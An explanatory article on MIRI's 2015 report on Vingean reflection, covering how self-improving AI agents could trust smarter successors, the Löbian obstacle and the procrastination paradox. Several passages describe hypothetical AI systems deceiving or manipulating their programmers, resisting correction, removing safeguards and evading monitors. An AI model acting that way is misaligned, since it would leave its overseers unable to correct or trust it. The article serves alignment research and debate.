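# "Vingean Reflection" (2015) and MIRI's agent foundations agenda

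## The report and the research agenda it supported

*Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents* is a technical report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California. MIRI released it on January 15, 2015. The report is about how an AI system can reason reliably about later versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. Fallenstein and Soares call this Vingean reflection, after the author Vernor Vinge, who emphasized how hard it is for people to predict the behavior of smarter-than-human machines.

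The abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New report*, explains the motivation for the research. An AI able to improve itself might come to far surpass human intelligence, and whether that went well for people would depend on how soundly the first version judged its replacements. "Vingean Reflection" surveys work on agents that judge their replacements by formal proof. It expresses doubt that real systems will ever act on proofs alone, but describes proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

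### Terms

In this literature, an agent is a system that pursues goals by taking a series of actions. The usual way to write down those goals is a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Self-modification is when an agent rewrites its own program. Building a new agent to carry on the work raises the same issues, and in both cases the result is a successor, whose design the first agent has to approve. If each successor were also better at designing successors, the result might be an intelligence explosion, an idea that I. J. Good put forward in 1965. An aligned system is a smarter-than-human one that reliably pursues beneficial goals, and people would want alignment to persist through all of these changes.

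The rest of the vocabulary comes from logic. A formal theory is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further sentences, exact enough for a machine to apply. A proof is a finite chain of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger condition, since a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. The difference matters to an agent that acts on proofs, because a consistent but unsound theory could prove "this successor is safe" when the successor is not safe.

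*Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an outside commentary on MIRI's work, describes the problem as building an agent that pursues a goal, is willing to modify itself, and very probably still pursues the same goal afterward. This is difficult because no agent can formally trust its own reasoning, in the sense of believing that whatever it believes is true.

### Publication history

The report supports MIRI's research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), which MIRI had released a few weeks earlier, in December 2014. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* lists six supporting papers, one for each major problem area. The report was the fourth to come out.

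In July 2016 MIRI added a note to that overview, announcing that the agenda would appear under a new title in a Springer anthology, *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*. The chapter came out in 2017. MIRI changed the title to avoid confusion with a second agenda, on machine learning, that it was about to pursue in parallel. The second agenda became Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues' *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which covers eight topics, most of them about giving learning systems the right objectives or limiting the damage when the objectives are wrong. Taylor and colleagues note that the older agenda puts significant weight on a separate program, highly reliable agent design, which seeks a general understanding of how to build reasoning systems that dependably pursue whatever objectives they have. Vingean reflection belongs to that program and has no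 counterpart among the eight topics.

The retitled text, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), keeps the original's report number and most of its wording but tones down some claims.

### Three challenges and six research areas

Both versions start from the premise that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A superintelligent agent would therefore by default have reason to take resources that people are using, and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to correct it. Soares and Fallenstein see three challenges here: designing an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals, and ensuring that the agent cooperates while its programmers repair the mistakes they will inevitably have made. Four of the six research areas fall under the first challenge because, according to Soares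 and Fallenstein, it offers the most questions that people can already work on.

| Part of the agenda | Research area | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Highly reliable agent design | Realistic world-models | How should an agent learn about, and act in, a world that contains the agent itself? |
| Highly reliable agent design | Decision theory | Given an agent, its surroundings and some preferences, which available action is best? |
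| Highly reliable agent design | Logical uncertainty | How should an agent weigh claims that follow from what it knows but that it has not had time to work out? |
| Highly reliable agent design | Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason reliably about agents smarter than itself? |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility | What sort of reasoning lets an agent treat itself as unfinished and possibly flawed, and so accept correction? |
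| Value specification | Value learning | How can a system learn what its operators value, and pursue it? |

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work suggests what an answer to the first question would look like. His agent receives one bit per turn from its environment and tries to predict the next. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and is scored on how well it predicts. But Solomonoff's agent is outside its environment, while a real agent runs on hardware inside it. A real agent should therefore consider only environments that contain it, and nobody had worked out which environments those are or how to define simplicity among them. Goals add a further problem. Suppose an agent's goal is to produce diamond, defined by its atomic structure, and the agent then adopts a model of the world based on quantum physics. It needs a way to identify atoms in the new model.

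The puzzle in decision theory is that a deterministic program will take exactly one action, but to choose well it must consider what would happen if it took the others. Standard causal reasoning handles this badly when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The agent cannot influence its copy, so causal reasoning recommends betrayal, even though the copy will make the same choice.

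The agenda illustrates logical uncertainty with a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner may know every part of the machine and still not know where the ball will come out. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows all the consequences of its beliefs. This limitation was hard to fix. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and three colleagues defined a desirable starting assignment of probabilities to logical sentences, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed the same year that no computation can approximate it.

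The shutdown problem, a toy version of corrigibility, is to find preferences that make an agent switch off when someone presses a button, without giving it any reason to cause or prevent the press. In value learning, the worry is that the same examples can fit several different accounts of what humans value. A system trained on scenes of happy people might conclude that humans value human-shaped things with happy expressions, and start building animatronic dolls.

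Vingean reflection is the last of the four reliability topics and builds on the third, logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein admit that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about its successors. They treat the problem separately because they expect people to reach superintelligence indirectly, by building a generally intelligent system that then creates or becomes something smarter, so the outcome would depend on the first system's judgment. They also think the task differs in kind from verifying ordinary software. Present verification tools could establish that a "smart" military drone obeys its rules of engagement. Verifying an artificial general that runs a whole war would be different, because it will come up with strategies nobody expected, and by what Soares and Fallenstein call the Vingean principle, no agent can predict in detail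 what a smarter one will do.

### Why theory should come first

The case for studying such questions begins with the limits of testing. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs by variation and selection, that was meant to make an oscillator. Instead, it turned the printed tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution on a simulated board that included only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that good behavior in tests cannot justify confidence in a system whose plans may lie beyond its programmers' experience and imagination. Because the stakes are so high, they want an explanation of why the system should continue to behave well.

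The radio is good evidence that search processes exploit what their designers left out. It is weaker evidence that formal theory is the remedy, because a proof about an idealized circuit board would have missed the radio just as the simulation would. Formal work helps here only if its model of the world includes whatever the system can exploit, and building such a model is a large part of what makes the world-models problem hard.

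Soares and Fallenstein say that an adequate account would state exactly what problem the system should solve and explain why this particular system will solve it. The explanation can't be given until there is a system, but the problem can be stated beforehand, and they use chess to show how useful such a statement can be.

MIRI's agenda aimed to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon did for chess in 1950. In an 1836 essay on Maelzel's Mechanical Turk, an exhibit that appeared to play chess by machinery, Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no mere machine could play the game. Gears could carry out the steps of Charles Babbage's calculating machine, he reasoned, because each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, no move follows necessarily from the position, and even if a player's own move did, the opponent's would not. Shannon answered this argument by describing an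 idealized player that maps every legal move and reply to the end of the game as a branching tree, then works backward from the finished games to find the best first move. No computer can build the full tree, but it defines what a good move is, and designers of practical shortcuts need that definition to tell good shortcuts from bad ones.

All this shows that theory would be useful, but the agenda makes the stronger claim that in this field theory must come before the machines are built. Soares and Fallenstein concede that practice has often run ahead of theory, and that someone might even build a superintelligent system from poorly understood heuristics, since flawed causal reasoning could be good enough for the purpose. But they consider it unlikely that anyone could then align it. In December 2014 they wrote that when an error could kill people, "it is crucial that the theory come first."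 In the revised text they call only for "certain theoretical insights" to come first, and they say theory would make aligned systems "markedly easier" to design, where they had earlier said "drastically easier." The later version is easier to defend. It also makes the choice of insights more important, since it no longer implies that all of the theory has to be in place.

### The four selection criteria

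MIRI chose problems for the agenda that it considered tractable, uncrowded, focused, and unsafe to leave to machines.

Vingean reflection was a tractable problem in 2014, meaning that it was concrete and allowed immediate progress. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) had built a model of a self-modifying agent in formal logic and shown how simple designs fail. Some let the agent put off an important task forever. Others run into the Löbian obstacle, which prevents an agent that relies on proofs from approving a successor that relies on the same theory. The agenda cites this paper for its partial solutions. A later post on open problems, also titled *Vingean Reflection*, reports that newer models avoid both failures, but that researchers are dissatisfied with those models and haven't said clearly why. Researchers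 had theorems to prove and proved them, but it is harder to judge whether this shrank the original problem, because nobody has stated exactly what is missing, even though the program set out to state problems exactly.

An uncrowded problem is one that few people study and that ordinary AI research may never solve. The agenda describes program verification techniques as absolutely crucial but leaves them out because a lively community already works on them. Vingean reflection easily counts as uncrowded. Apart from Vinge's essay and some classical logic, nearly everything the agenda cites on the problem itself comes from MIRI's own circle. This is a reason to expect that an extra researcher would make a difference, but it is weak evidence of whether the problem is worth the researcher's time, since a field can also be empty because others looked at it and moved on.

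Focus means that the results should help people build aligned systems, not just intelligent ones. The authors acknowledge the complaint that decision theory and logical uncertainty sound like generic AI research. The complaint has less force against Vingean reflection, because a system could improve itself by trial and error with no assurance that its goals survive each step, and that assurance is what matters for safety. Abram Demski makes the same case in *Understanding Trust*, a later work on agents that maximize expected utility. He argues that safeguards are not enough for a highly capable system, which must also have no motive to remove them, whether by rewriting itself or by manipulating people.

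Vingean reflection has the most trouble meeting the criterion about machines. Soares and Fallenstein expect AI systems to take over much of computer science, and they are content to leave computer vision to those systems, since almost any agent has its own reasons to want better vision. But nobody can safely ask an agent with incentives to deceive its programmers to design the cure for those incentives, so error tolerance can't be left to machines in the same way. Vingean reflection looks more like vision than error tolerance in this respect. According to the agenda, agents by default want to preserve their preferences, and an agent of that kind would want successors that share its goals. If its goals were good to begin with, it would have the same interest in solving the problem as its makers.

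The December 2014 text gives the best answer to this. An agent can aim for a reliable successor and still be bad at recognizing one, and its makers need to know enough to tell. Soares and Fallenstein compare this to improving a system's methods for updating probabilities. People who understand Bayesian reasoning, the standard theory of how evidence should change a probability, can ask a machine for better approximations to it, while people without that theory could only ask for "good ways" to update and couldn't check the results.

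*Trustworthy automated philosophy?* considers a cautious plan in which an early agent improves itself in modest steps, while its makers shut down and repair any successor in which they detect a bug. Given certain assumptions about the first agent, the author finds it plausible that after a 13-fold or even a 190-fold improvement the agent would still be aligned and would be much better than the human team at inventing sufficiently reliable forms of reasoning. But the author does not trust the scheme to carry a system through an entire intelligence explosion. On this view, people need a theory good enough for the early steps, and the machines could find the full solution. That would leave people a smaller task than the one the agenda describes.

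### The objection that safety cannot run ahead of capability

When the agenda came out, readers discussed it on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. One commenter, who had read the paper closely and liked it, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced machine intelligence existed. The commenter thought that safety and capability would have to evolve together, and that an agenda that did not at least monitor work on capability might need revising. The commenter had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

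Soares replied with the chess example: writing a chess program is much easier with a computer at hand, but Shannon's idealized solution was still a great advance on Poe's reasoning. Soares agreed that a prototype of general intelligence would be immensely valuable, but none existed, it might be some time before one did, and it seemed imprudent to him to neglect safety until then.

The comparison with chess also drew the objection that engineers who knew the basic physics still needed experiments to build long bridges and working aircraft, because they could not calculate from first principles how materials and airflow would behave. Soares accepted this and said that practical work was necessary both before and after the theory. He claimed only that in 2014 concepts were scarcer than practical work, and that the AI systems of the day were too far from general intelligence for safety experiments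 on them to have a high chance of mattering later.

A deeper disagreement was over whether general intelligence has an ideal form. One critic argued that every known example, including the human brain, is a collection of learned heuristics, with no sign of a perfect procedure that they approximate. If so, researchers might be searching for a Shannon-style solution that does not exist. Soares answered that building general intelligence is strictly easier with unlimited computing power, so anyone who knew how to build it with limited power should be able to say how to build it with unlimited power. He said nobody could yet do even this in a way that would work reliably. The critic pointed to AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent with unlimited computation. Soares objected that AIXI leaves open the questions on the agenda, including how an agent should reason about a world that contains it.

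Soares conceded that general intelligence could probably come from accumulating heuristics and ways of learning them, much as evolution had produced it. But Soares expected a system built that way to be very hard to align, and to deceive and manipulate its programmers by default.

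## The argument that a smarter successor must be judged in the abstract

The case for studying Vingean reflection is short. In the abstract that MIRI published with the report, and in the matching part of the agenda, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If a system reaches superintelligence by improving itself or by building a successor, the outcome depends on how well the first system reasons about its successors.
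2. An agent cannot predict in detail what a smarter successor will do.
3. It must therefore judge the successor by abstract properties.
4. A useful formal model has to reflect this, and expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, does not.
5. Formal proof does reflect it, and is the best formal model of abstract reasoning available.

### How much depends on the first system

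Soares and Fallenstein write that the impact of a self-modifying system "depends entirely upon the correctness of the original agent's reasoning" about its modifications. "Entirely" is too strong, because an agent with bad goals could reason flawlessly and pass those goals on intact, and people or earlier versions of the system might catch a bad successor and stop it. It is still true, though, that at some point a reasoner has to approve a system smarter than itself, and that a mistake then may be hard to reverse. This would hold even if no single agent ever rewrote itself and the improvements came from people and AI systems working together in a laboratory.

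Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself would probably avoid doing so, because it would have the same reasons people have to fear more capable systems, even if those systems were improved versions of itself. Salib allows that some AIs might be able to improve themselves but unable to recognize the risk, and that others might solve the alignment problem and go ahead safely. If Salib is right, self-improvement is less likely, but Vingean reflection matters a great deal in the remaining cases, because the reckless AI and the safe one differ in how well they judge their successors.

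### The Vingean principle

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and compared this change to the rise of human life on Earth. Twenty years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the Vingean principle after him in a draft paper on "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very like themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. According to the announcement of the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Paul Christiano, later a critic of this line of work, helped refine the research at a MIRI workshop in November 2012.

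Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used the principle as a requirement on theorems. As Demski explains, a theorem about one agent trusting another must allow for the possibility that the first agent cannot predict what the second will do.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the technical explanation website Arbital, illustrates the idea with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have known its moves in advance. But they knew how it searched the tree of moves and replies, which gave them good reason to expect it to play to win. As observers become more confident that a chess program is strong, they become more certain that it will win but less certain of its next move.

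Arbital restricts the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play, which excludes tic-tac-toe. A reader of the Arbital page objected that someone with enough time could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict every move. This is correct, and it shows that the principle depends on limited time. An agent could simulate a successor that ran the same program a thousand times faster, but not quickly enough to be useful. Soares and Fallenstein therefore go slightly too far when they claim that a successor whose every action the first agent could check would not be smarter in any way. Such a successor could still be much faster. This makes little difference in practice, because an agent that needs centuries to check a successor cannot wait for the result.

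The first agent can still make partial predictions, just as a spectator could be sure that Deep Blue would make only legal moves. But it lacks a complete list of the successor's responses, so it has to rely on general facts, such as what the successor is trying to achieve and how it chooses. According to Arbital, this becomes a rule in the theory of tiling agents that the successor's observations, internal states and actions may appear only inside quantifiers, the logical phrases "for every" and "there exists". An agent can believe that "for every position, the program picks a legal move" without having a belief about any particular position.

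An agent could judge a successor abstractly by proving things about it, or by testing it on a thousand sample tasks and generalizing from the results. The Vingean principle rules out exhaustive prediction, but it leaves open whether proof, statistics or something else should replace it.

### Why expected utility maximization fails as a model

An agent that maximizes expected utility works out the possible outcomes of each action, weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, and takes the action with the highest total. When choices come in sequence, the usual method is backward induction, which starts with the last choices and works back to the first.

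Suppose an agent manages a small power grid with a reserve generator. Its current program can't measure demand, so it always starts the generator. The agent could hand control to a successor that measures demand before deciding whether to start it.

| Demand | Probability | Utility if the generator starts | Utility if it stays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.6 | 10 | 4 |
| Low | 0.4 | 0 | 5 |

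The present program has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The agent evaluates the successor by working backward from the end of the tree. If demand is high, starting the generator yields 10 and leaving it off yields 4. If demand is low, starting it yields 0 and leaving it off yields 5. The successor has the same utility function, so the agent concludes that the successor will choose the better action in each case, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. Since 8 is more than 6, the agent approves the successor.

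The agent reached the right answer here, but only by working out what the successor would do on both branches. If it had treated the successor's decisions as coin flips, it would have valued the successor at 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 5.2 and rejected it. And once the agent knows the right choices, it doesn't need an intelligent successor, because a simple rule that started the generator only when demand was high would do just as well.

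Backward induction becomes impractical for a longer series of decisions. With 20 such decisions, the tree has 4<sup>20</sup> endpoints, or about 1.1 trillion. But it would be the wrong model even for an agent that could search the whole tree, because the agent would have done all of the successor's thinking in advance. The model therefore can't represent an agent trusting a successor that knows better than it does.

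An abstract argument requires less. If the agent can show that, whatever the demand, the successor will choose an action at least as good as starting the generator, then it knows the successor is worth at least 6 without working out any of the successor's choices. The agent does not learn the true value, 8, but it knows that the change will not make things worse.

A model can use expected utility and still respect the Vingean principle, provided it doesn't assume that the agent has worked out everything that follows from its beliefs. In March 2025 Demski, with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, sketched a theorem about an agent that maximizes expected utility and knows the rule by which it will make a later choice, but not what that choice will be. Under demanding assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Each self-modification may change only one later choice, and the agent's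 estimate of the value of "whatever action turns out to be best" must be at least as high as the value of the action that really is best. In the power grid example, the agent would have to value the successor at 8 or more before working out what the successor would do. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle."

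### Why Fallenstein and Soares turned to formal proof

A proof can cover every action a system might take without listing any of them. For example, if the last instruction in a heater's control program replaces any setting above 60 degrees with 60, we can prove that the setting will never exceed 60, however complicated the rest of the program is. The proof assumes that the rest of the program cannot alter that instruction, but a self-modifying system might be able to. For such a system, the proof would also have to cover every change the system might make to itself.

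Soares and Fallenstein also give the high stakes as a reason to use formal logic. People often use it when they need extremely high reliability, as in autopilot software, and the two suggest that an agent about to create something smarter than itself might need similar assurance. The agent could reserve something like formal verification for critical decisions and do most of its reasoning in other ways.

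Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real agents would run on proofs alone, so in the abstract MIRI published, they say only that work on proofs "may lead to insights applicable to more realistic approaches." That depends on proof-based agents failing in ways similar to more realistic ones. The Löbian obstacle is the main test. If it arises only because an agent requires proof, studying it will reveal little about agents that don't.

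Another objection is that a good general reasoner would need no special theory of successors. Soares and Fallenstein concede this for a perfect reasoner, but they answer that human reasoning is fallible and the decision to build a successor is critically important, so it is prudent to verify an agent's methods for this case specifically. They also expect the work to show what kind of reasoning under logical uncertainty the case requires. Human fallibility is a good reason to test an AI's judgment of its successors before relying on it, but a weaker reason to develop a separate theory, because the theory would come from the same fallible people.

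### Whether agents that do not rely on proof escape the problem

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano argues that a competent reasoner would handle successors correctly without any special machinery. Suppose an agent shares our values and can estimate any quantity as well as we can, including how much good a proposed successor would do. If its estimates are not predictably too high or too low, it will give the successor the right weight and strike the right balance between reliability and efficiency. It does not need an axiom that its own reasoning is sound. People have no such axiom, and Christiano thinks they trust themselves only as far as experience has shown them to be trustworthy.

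On this view, an agent should treat its own judgments like those of wise peers, as evidence that it may later have reason to set aside. Christiano gives the example of the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability." A reasoner that notices it has assigned 49% can change its mind and believe the sentence. This does not fully remove the paradox. If the sentence refers to the reasoner's current probability, any figure below 50% makes it true and any other figure makes it false, so no figure is accurate. But this does little damage because the reasoner is wrong about only one strange sentence, whereas a single contradiction in a system of classical logic lets the system prove anything.

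Christiano's argument is weakest where it assumes that the agent's estimates will be good. An agent could have an excellent record in ordinary engineering and no experience with systems smarter than itself. Christiano replies that earlier versions of a system can watch their successors at work, and that monitors could look for a successor's calculation of when to deceive. He also thinks talk of "billions" of changes is misleading, because ten improvements of 30% each already multiply efficiency by more than 13, and a system that has improved that much has made its earlier design work obsolete.

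A longer series of changes requires more confidence in each one. If each change had an independent 1% chance of corrupting the system's goals, the goals would have about a 90% chance of surviving ten changes, but only about a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand. Testing and monitoring might provide enough confidence for ten changes, while a very long series would need something much closer to proof. Christiano expects the failures of related changes to be correlated, which would make a long series safer than this calculation suggests.

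Ordinary software engineering suggests another possible solution. No general method can decide how every program will behave, but engineers still prove useful facts about programs by writing them to be easy to analyze. An agent could likewise build only successors that it can analyze. This would deal with safe successors whose safety is hard to prove, but MIRI was worried about successors that will act on proofs they have yet to find. The first agent has to trust those proofs in advance, and it cannot do so merely by inspecting a simple program.

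Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answered reviewers who had raised similar doubts during a grant evaluation. Soares agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. He said MIRI used logic because it was the main mathematical tool for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7", and would gladly switch to better tools. According to Soares, the systems MIRI had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do, but any artificial general intelligence would have to manage uncertainty in some problems because it could not work out everything that follows from what it knows. He argued that real agents would rely on heuristics, but that a heuristic approximating an unworkable method probably wouldn't work well either. Soares added that diagonalization, the technique of constructing a case that refers to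 a reasoner's own output and defeats it, is not specific to logic. Christiano's 50% sentence applies diagonalization to a reasoner that uses probabilities.

The point about heuristics is persuasive only if they approximate some ideal method. If intelligence is a collection of learned habits with no ideal behind it, as one of the agenda's early critics believed, then the failure of an ideal reasoner has no obvious bearing on real ones. An impossibility theorem applies only to reasoners that satisfy its assumptions. It can suggest where other reasoners might fail, but researchers would still have to show that they do.

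Researchers had studied some probabilistic reasoners, with mixed results. Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the obstacles carry over straightforwardly to early probabilistic logics. But as Demski recounts, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem, the source of the best-known obstacle, does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Both findings can be true, because a reasoner to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply can still run into other problems of self-reference. Armstrong's observation removed a reason for thinking that probabilistic agents couldn't trust their successors, though it didn't show that they would. Demski and two coauthors built on it when they sketched their theorem twelve years later.

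Soares agreed with critics that people would probably be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build. Soares also agreed that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid analogous problems, since people more or less trust themselves most of the time. MIRI wanted to turn that intuition into a formal theory. Soares suspected that the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

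## What the formal models prove

To study self-trust mathematically, researchers needed an agent simple enough to prove theorems about. The agent that Fallenstein and Soares described in 2014 makes one observation and takes one action. The action includes whatever program the agent leaves running afterward, so rewriting itself and leaving itself unchanged are both actions, just as moving a robot arm is. The function EU(o, a) gives the expected utility of taking action a after observation o. The agent never has to calculate this function and only needs a definition precise enough to reason about.

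### The suggester-verifier

The agent has a fallback policy, a rule that gives a default action for every observation. The rule can be as dull as "do nothing", which is at least unlikely to destroy the world. Another component, the suggester, searches for something better. Its designers can make it as clever as they like without trusting it, because it cannot act by itself. It can only submit an action a, along with a proof in some formal theory T that

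EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, default action)

The agent then checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. If the proof is faulty, or the suggester finds no proof, the agent takes the default action.

Anyone who believes T is sound can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, because whatever it observes, it takes either the default action or an action that T proves is no worse. Fallenstein and Soares wanted the agent to be able to make the same argument about a successor with the same design.

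### The step that needs soundness

Suppose one available action installs a successor that has its own suggester, fallback policy and theory, T′. The first agent must prove in T that installing this successor is at least as good as its own default action. The proof runs as follows:

1. The value of installing the successor is an average, over everything the successor might observe, of the value of what it will then do.
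2. If the successor took only its default actions, that average would be at least the value of the first agent's default action.
3. For every observation, the successor either takes its default action or takes one that T′ proves is no worse.
4. Whatever T′ proves is true.
5. The successor therefore always does at least as well as its own fallback policy, and installing it is at least as good as the first agent's default action.

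Steps 1 and 2 are assumptions about the world. The first agent gets step 3 by reading the successor's program. This is consistent with the Vingean principle because the first agent never works out which action the successor will choose. Step 4 is the claim that T′ is sound, which the first agent has to prove in T.

Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, rebuilt the proof for worlds described by causal graphs, which are diagrams showing how variables affect one another. This version also covers cases where a cosmic ray or a rival agent corrupts the successor during installation. The agent then needs less control over its surroundings, but the proof still needs step 4, which Soares lists as a separate premise.

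### Gödel, Löb and the Löbian obstacle

The natural choice is for the successor to keep the same theory, so that T′ is T. Step 4 then requires T to prove its own soundness, which includes the statement "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T also proves that 0 is not 1, it would prove that T does not prove 0 = 1. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including 0 = 1, so T would have proved its own consistency.

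Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out. If a theory is consistent, has axioms that a machine can recognize, and is strong enough for basic arithmetic, it cannot prove its own consistency. A theory that proved its own soundness would therefore be inconsistent, and an agent relying on it could find a proof to justify any action, however bad.

Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, gives a short derivation of the contradiction. Let G be an arithmetical sentence equivalent to "T does not prove G". T proves that if it proves G, then G is false. If T also asserts its own soundness, it proves that if it proves G, then G is true. T therefore proves that it does not prove G. But that statement is equivalent to G, so T also proves G, and it proves that it does so. T thus proves both that it proves G and that it does not.

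Löb's theorem is more specific. T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only for sentences φ that it already proves. Bailitis traces the theorem, published in 1955, to Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability, and notes that it implies Gödel's result. The implication follows from taking φ to be "0 = 1". In the agent's case, φ says that an action is at least as good as the successor's default. If T proved "if T proves φ, then φ" for every such claim, it would prove the claim for every action, which would make the fallback policy the worst possible.

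So an agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot complete step 4 for a successor that also uses ZFC, even an exact copy. This is called the Löbian obstacle. The agent could avoid it by predicting each of the successor's actions, but according to the Vingean principle, it cannot do that for a smarter successor.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself once it proves that the rewrite raises expected utility, has the same problem and another. It must prove that rewriting is strictly better than not rewriting, but if it doesn't rewrite, it remains a Gödel machine whose theory it cannot prove consistent. If that theory were inconsistent, the machine might accept any plan, including, by luck, the best one. Because it cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that a rewrite would be better.

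Löb's theorem remains relevant when computing time is limited. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version for agents with limited resources and applied it to cooperation. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Although each program's choice depends on the other's, they can prove that if their cooperation is provable, they will cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies that their cooperation is provable, so both cooperate.

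### The procrastination paradox

An agent that could prove its own soundness could also justify terrible decisions. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when or by whom. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will face the same situation at the next step. The agent reasons that its future self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the goal is met, so the agent concludes that it need not press the button now. It reasons the same way at every later step, so the button never gets pressed.

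In the formal model, pressing the button is worth 1, waiting is worth whatever the same agent achieves at the next step, and the default action is to press. If the agent reasons in a theory T that asserts its own soundness, it can prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing, so it waits at every step and never presses. An agent that relies on ZFC cannot prove this, so it presses by default. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. Any method that gives agents more self-trust must let them approve good successors without letting them pass a task along forever.

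### Partial solutions and their costs

One method uses a descending chain of theories. T<sub>0</sub> is ZFC, T<sub>1</sub> is T<sub>0</sub> with added axioms for the soundness of T<sub>0</sub>, T<sub>2</sub> adds the soundness of T<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent that uses T<sub>7</sub> can approve a successor that uses T<sub>6</sub>. After seven rewrites, the successor uses T<sub>0</sub>, and this argument can't justify another rewrite. Starting higher allows more rewrites, but each successor must still use a weaker theory than its maker, which is odd because the agents are supposed to be getting smarter.

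Marcello Herreshoff found a way to make the chain endless, known as "Marcello's Waterfall". According to the open-problems post *Vingean Reflection*, agents built on it fall into the procrastination paradox, because each believes its successor will achieve the goal. Fallenstein then constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next sound for a restricted class of sentences. These sentences state that a computer-checkable property holds at every point, such as "for every time t, the AI does not destroy the world up to time t".

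The restriction makes the trust safer because a finite calculation can refute any false sentence of this kind. A theory that proved a false one would contradict that calculation, so an agent can trust the next theory on these sentences if it knows only that the theory is consistent. "The button gets pressed at some time" is outside the class because no finite calculation can refute it. Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent can still compare expected utilities under this restriction if it discounts future rewards and can compute the quantities involved. The agent can then approve an unlimited series of rewrites, but each successor must adopt a different theory, so the agent still cannot trust an exact copy of itself.

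Model polymorphism lets an agent approve a copy that uses the same theory. The theory contains a symbol, κ, that stands for an unspecified number. When the theory proves a statement about κ, the agent may conclude that the statement holds for κ − 1. Suppose an agent wants things to stay safe for κ steps. Its copy will act one step later, so the copy needs to keep things safe for only κ − 1 steps, which the copy's proof guarantees. The method also avoids the procrastination paradox. However, the agent trusts its copy only about later decisions, and only for some of its goals.

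### What the solutions still could not do

After a summer workshop at MIRI, the open-problems post listed three tests that show what was missing.

In the imitation problem, an agent faces a difficult decision and sees a copy of itself, in the same situation, choose an action. The agent knows the copy takes only actions it has proved safe, so imitating it would save a lot of work. None of the agents described above can imitate the copy, because agents in an endless chain trust only their successors, and a polymorphic agent trusts its copies only about later decisions.

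The notebook problem is about trusting one's past self. An agent that is running out of memory proves a difficult statement and writes it in a notebook. A week later, it reads the note and concludes that it proved the statement, but it cannot conclude that the statement is true. Nik Weaver proposed letting the agent act as if a statement were true when it knows the statement is provable, without letting it believe the statement. This also works when the agent knows only that the statement is provably provable, and so on, which is enough to solve the notebook problem. It does not solve the imitation problem, because an agent watching its copy cannot tell how many layers of provability are involved.

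The AI suicide problem arises when an agent with a strict safety requirement cannot prove that it will be safe in the future and therefore wants to destroy itself. Agents in an endless chain avoid this, but they want to replace themselves with slightly different versions every time they examine their own code. Model polymorphism also avoids the problem, but Yudkowsky argued that it does so only technically, since the agent trusts its future self only because time has changed it in the right way.

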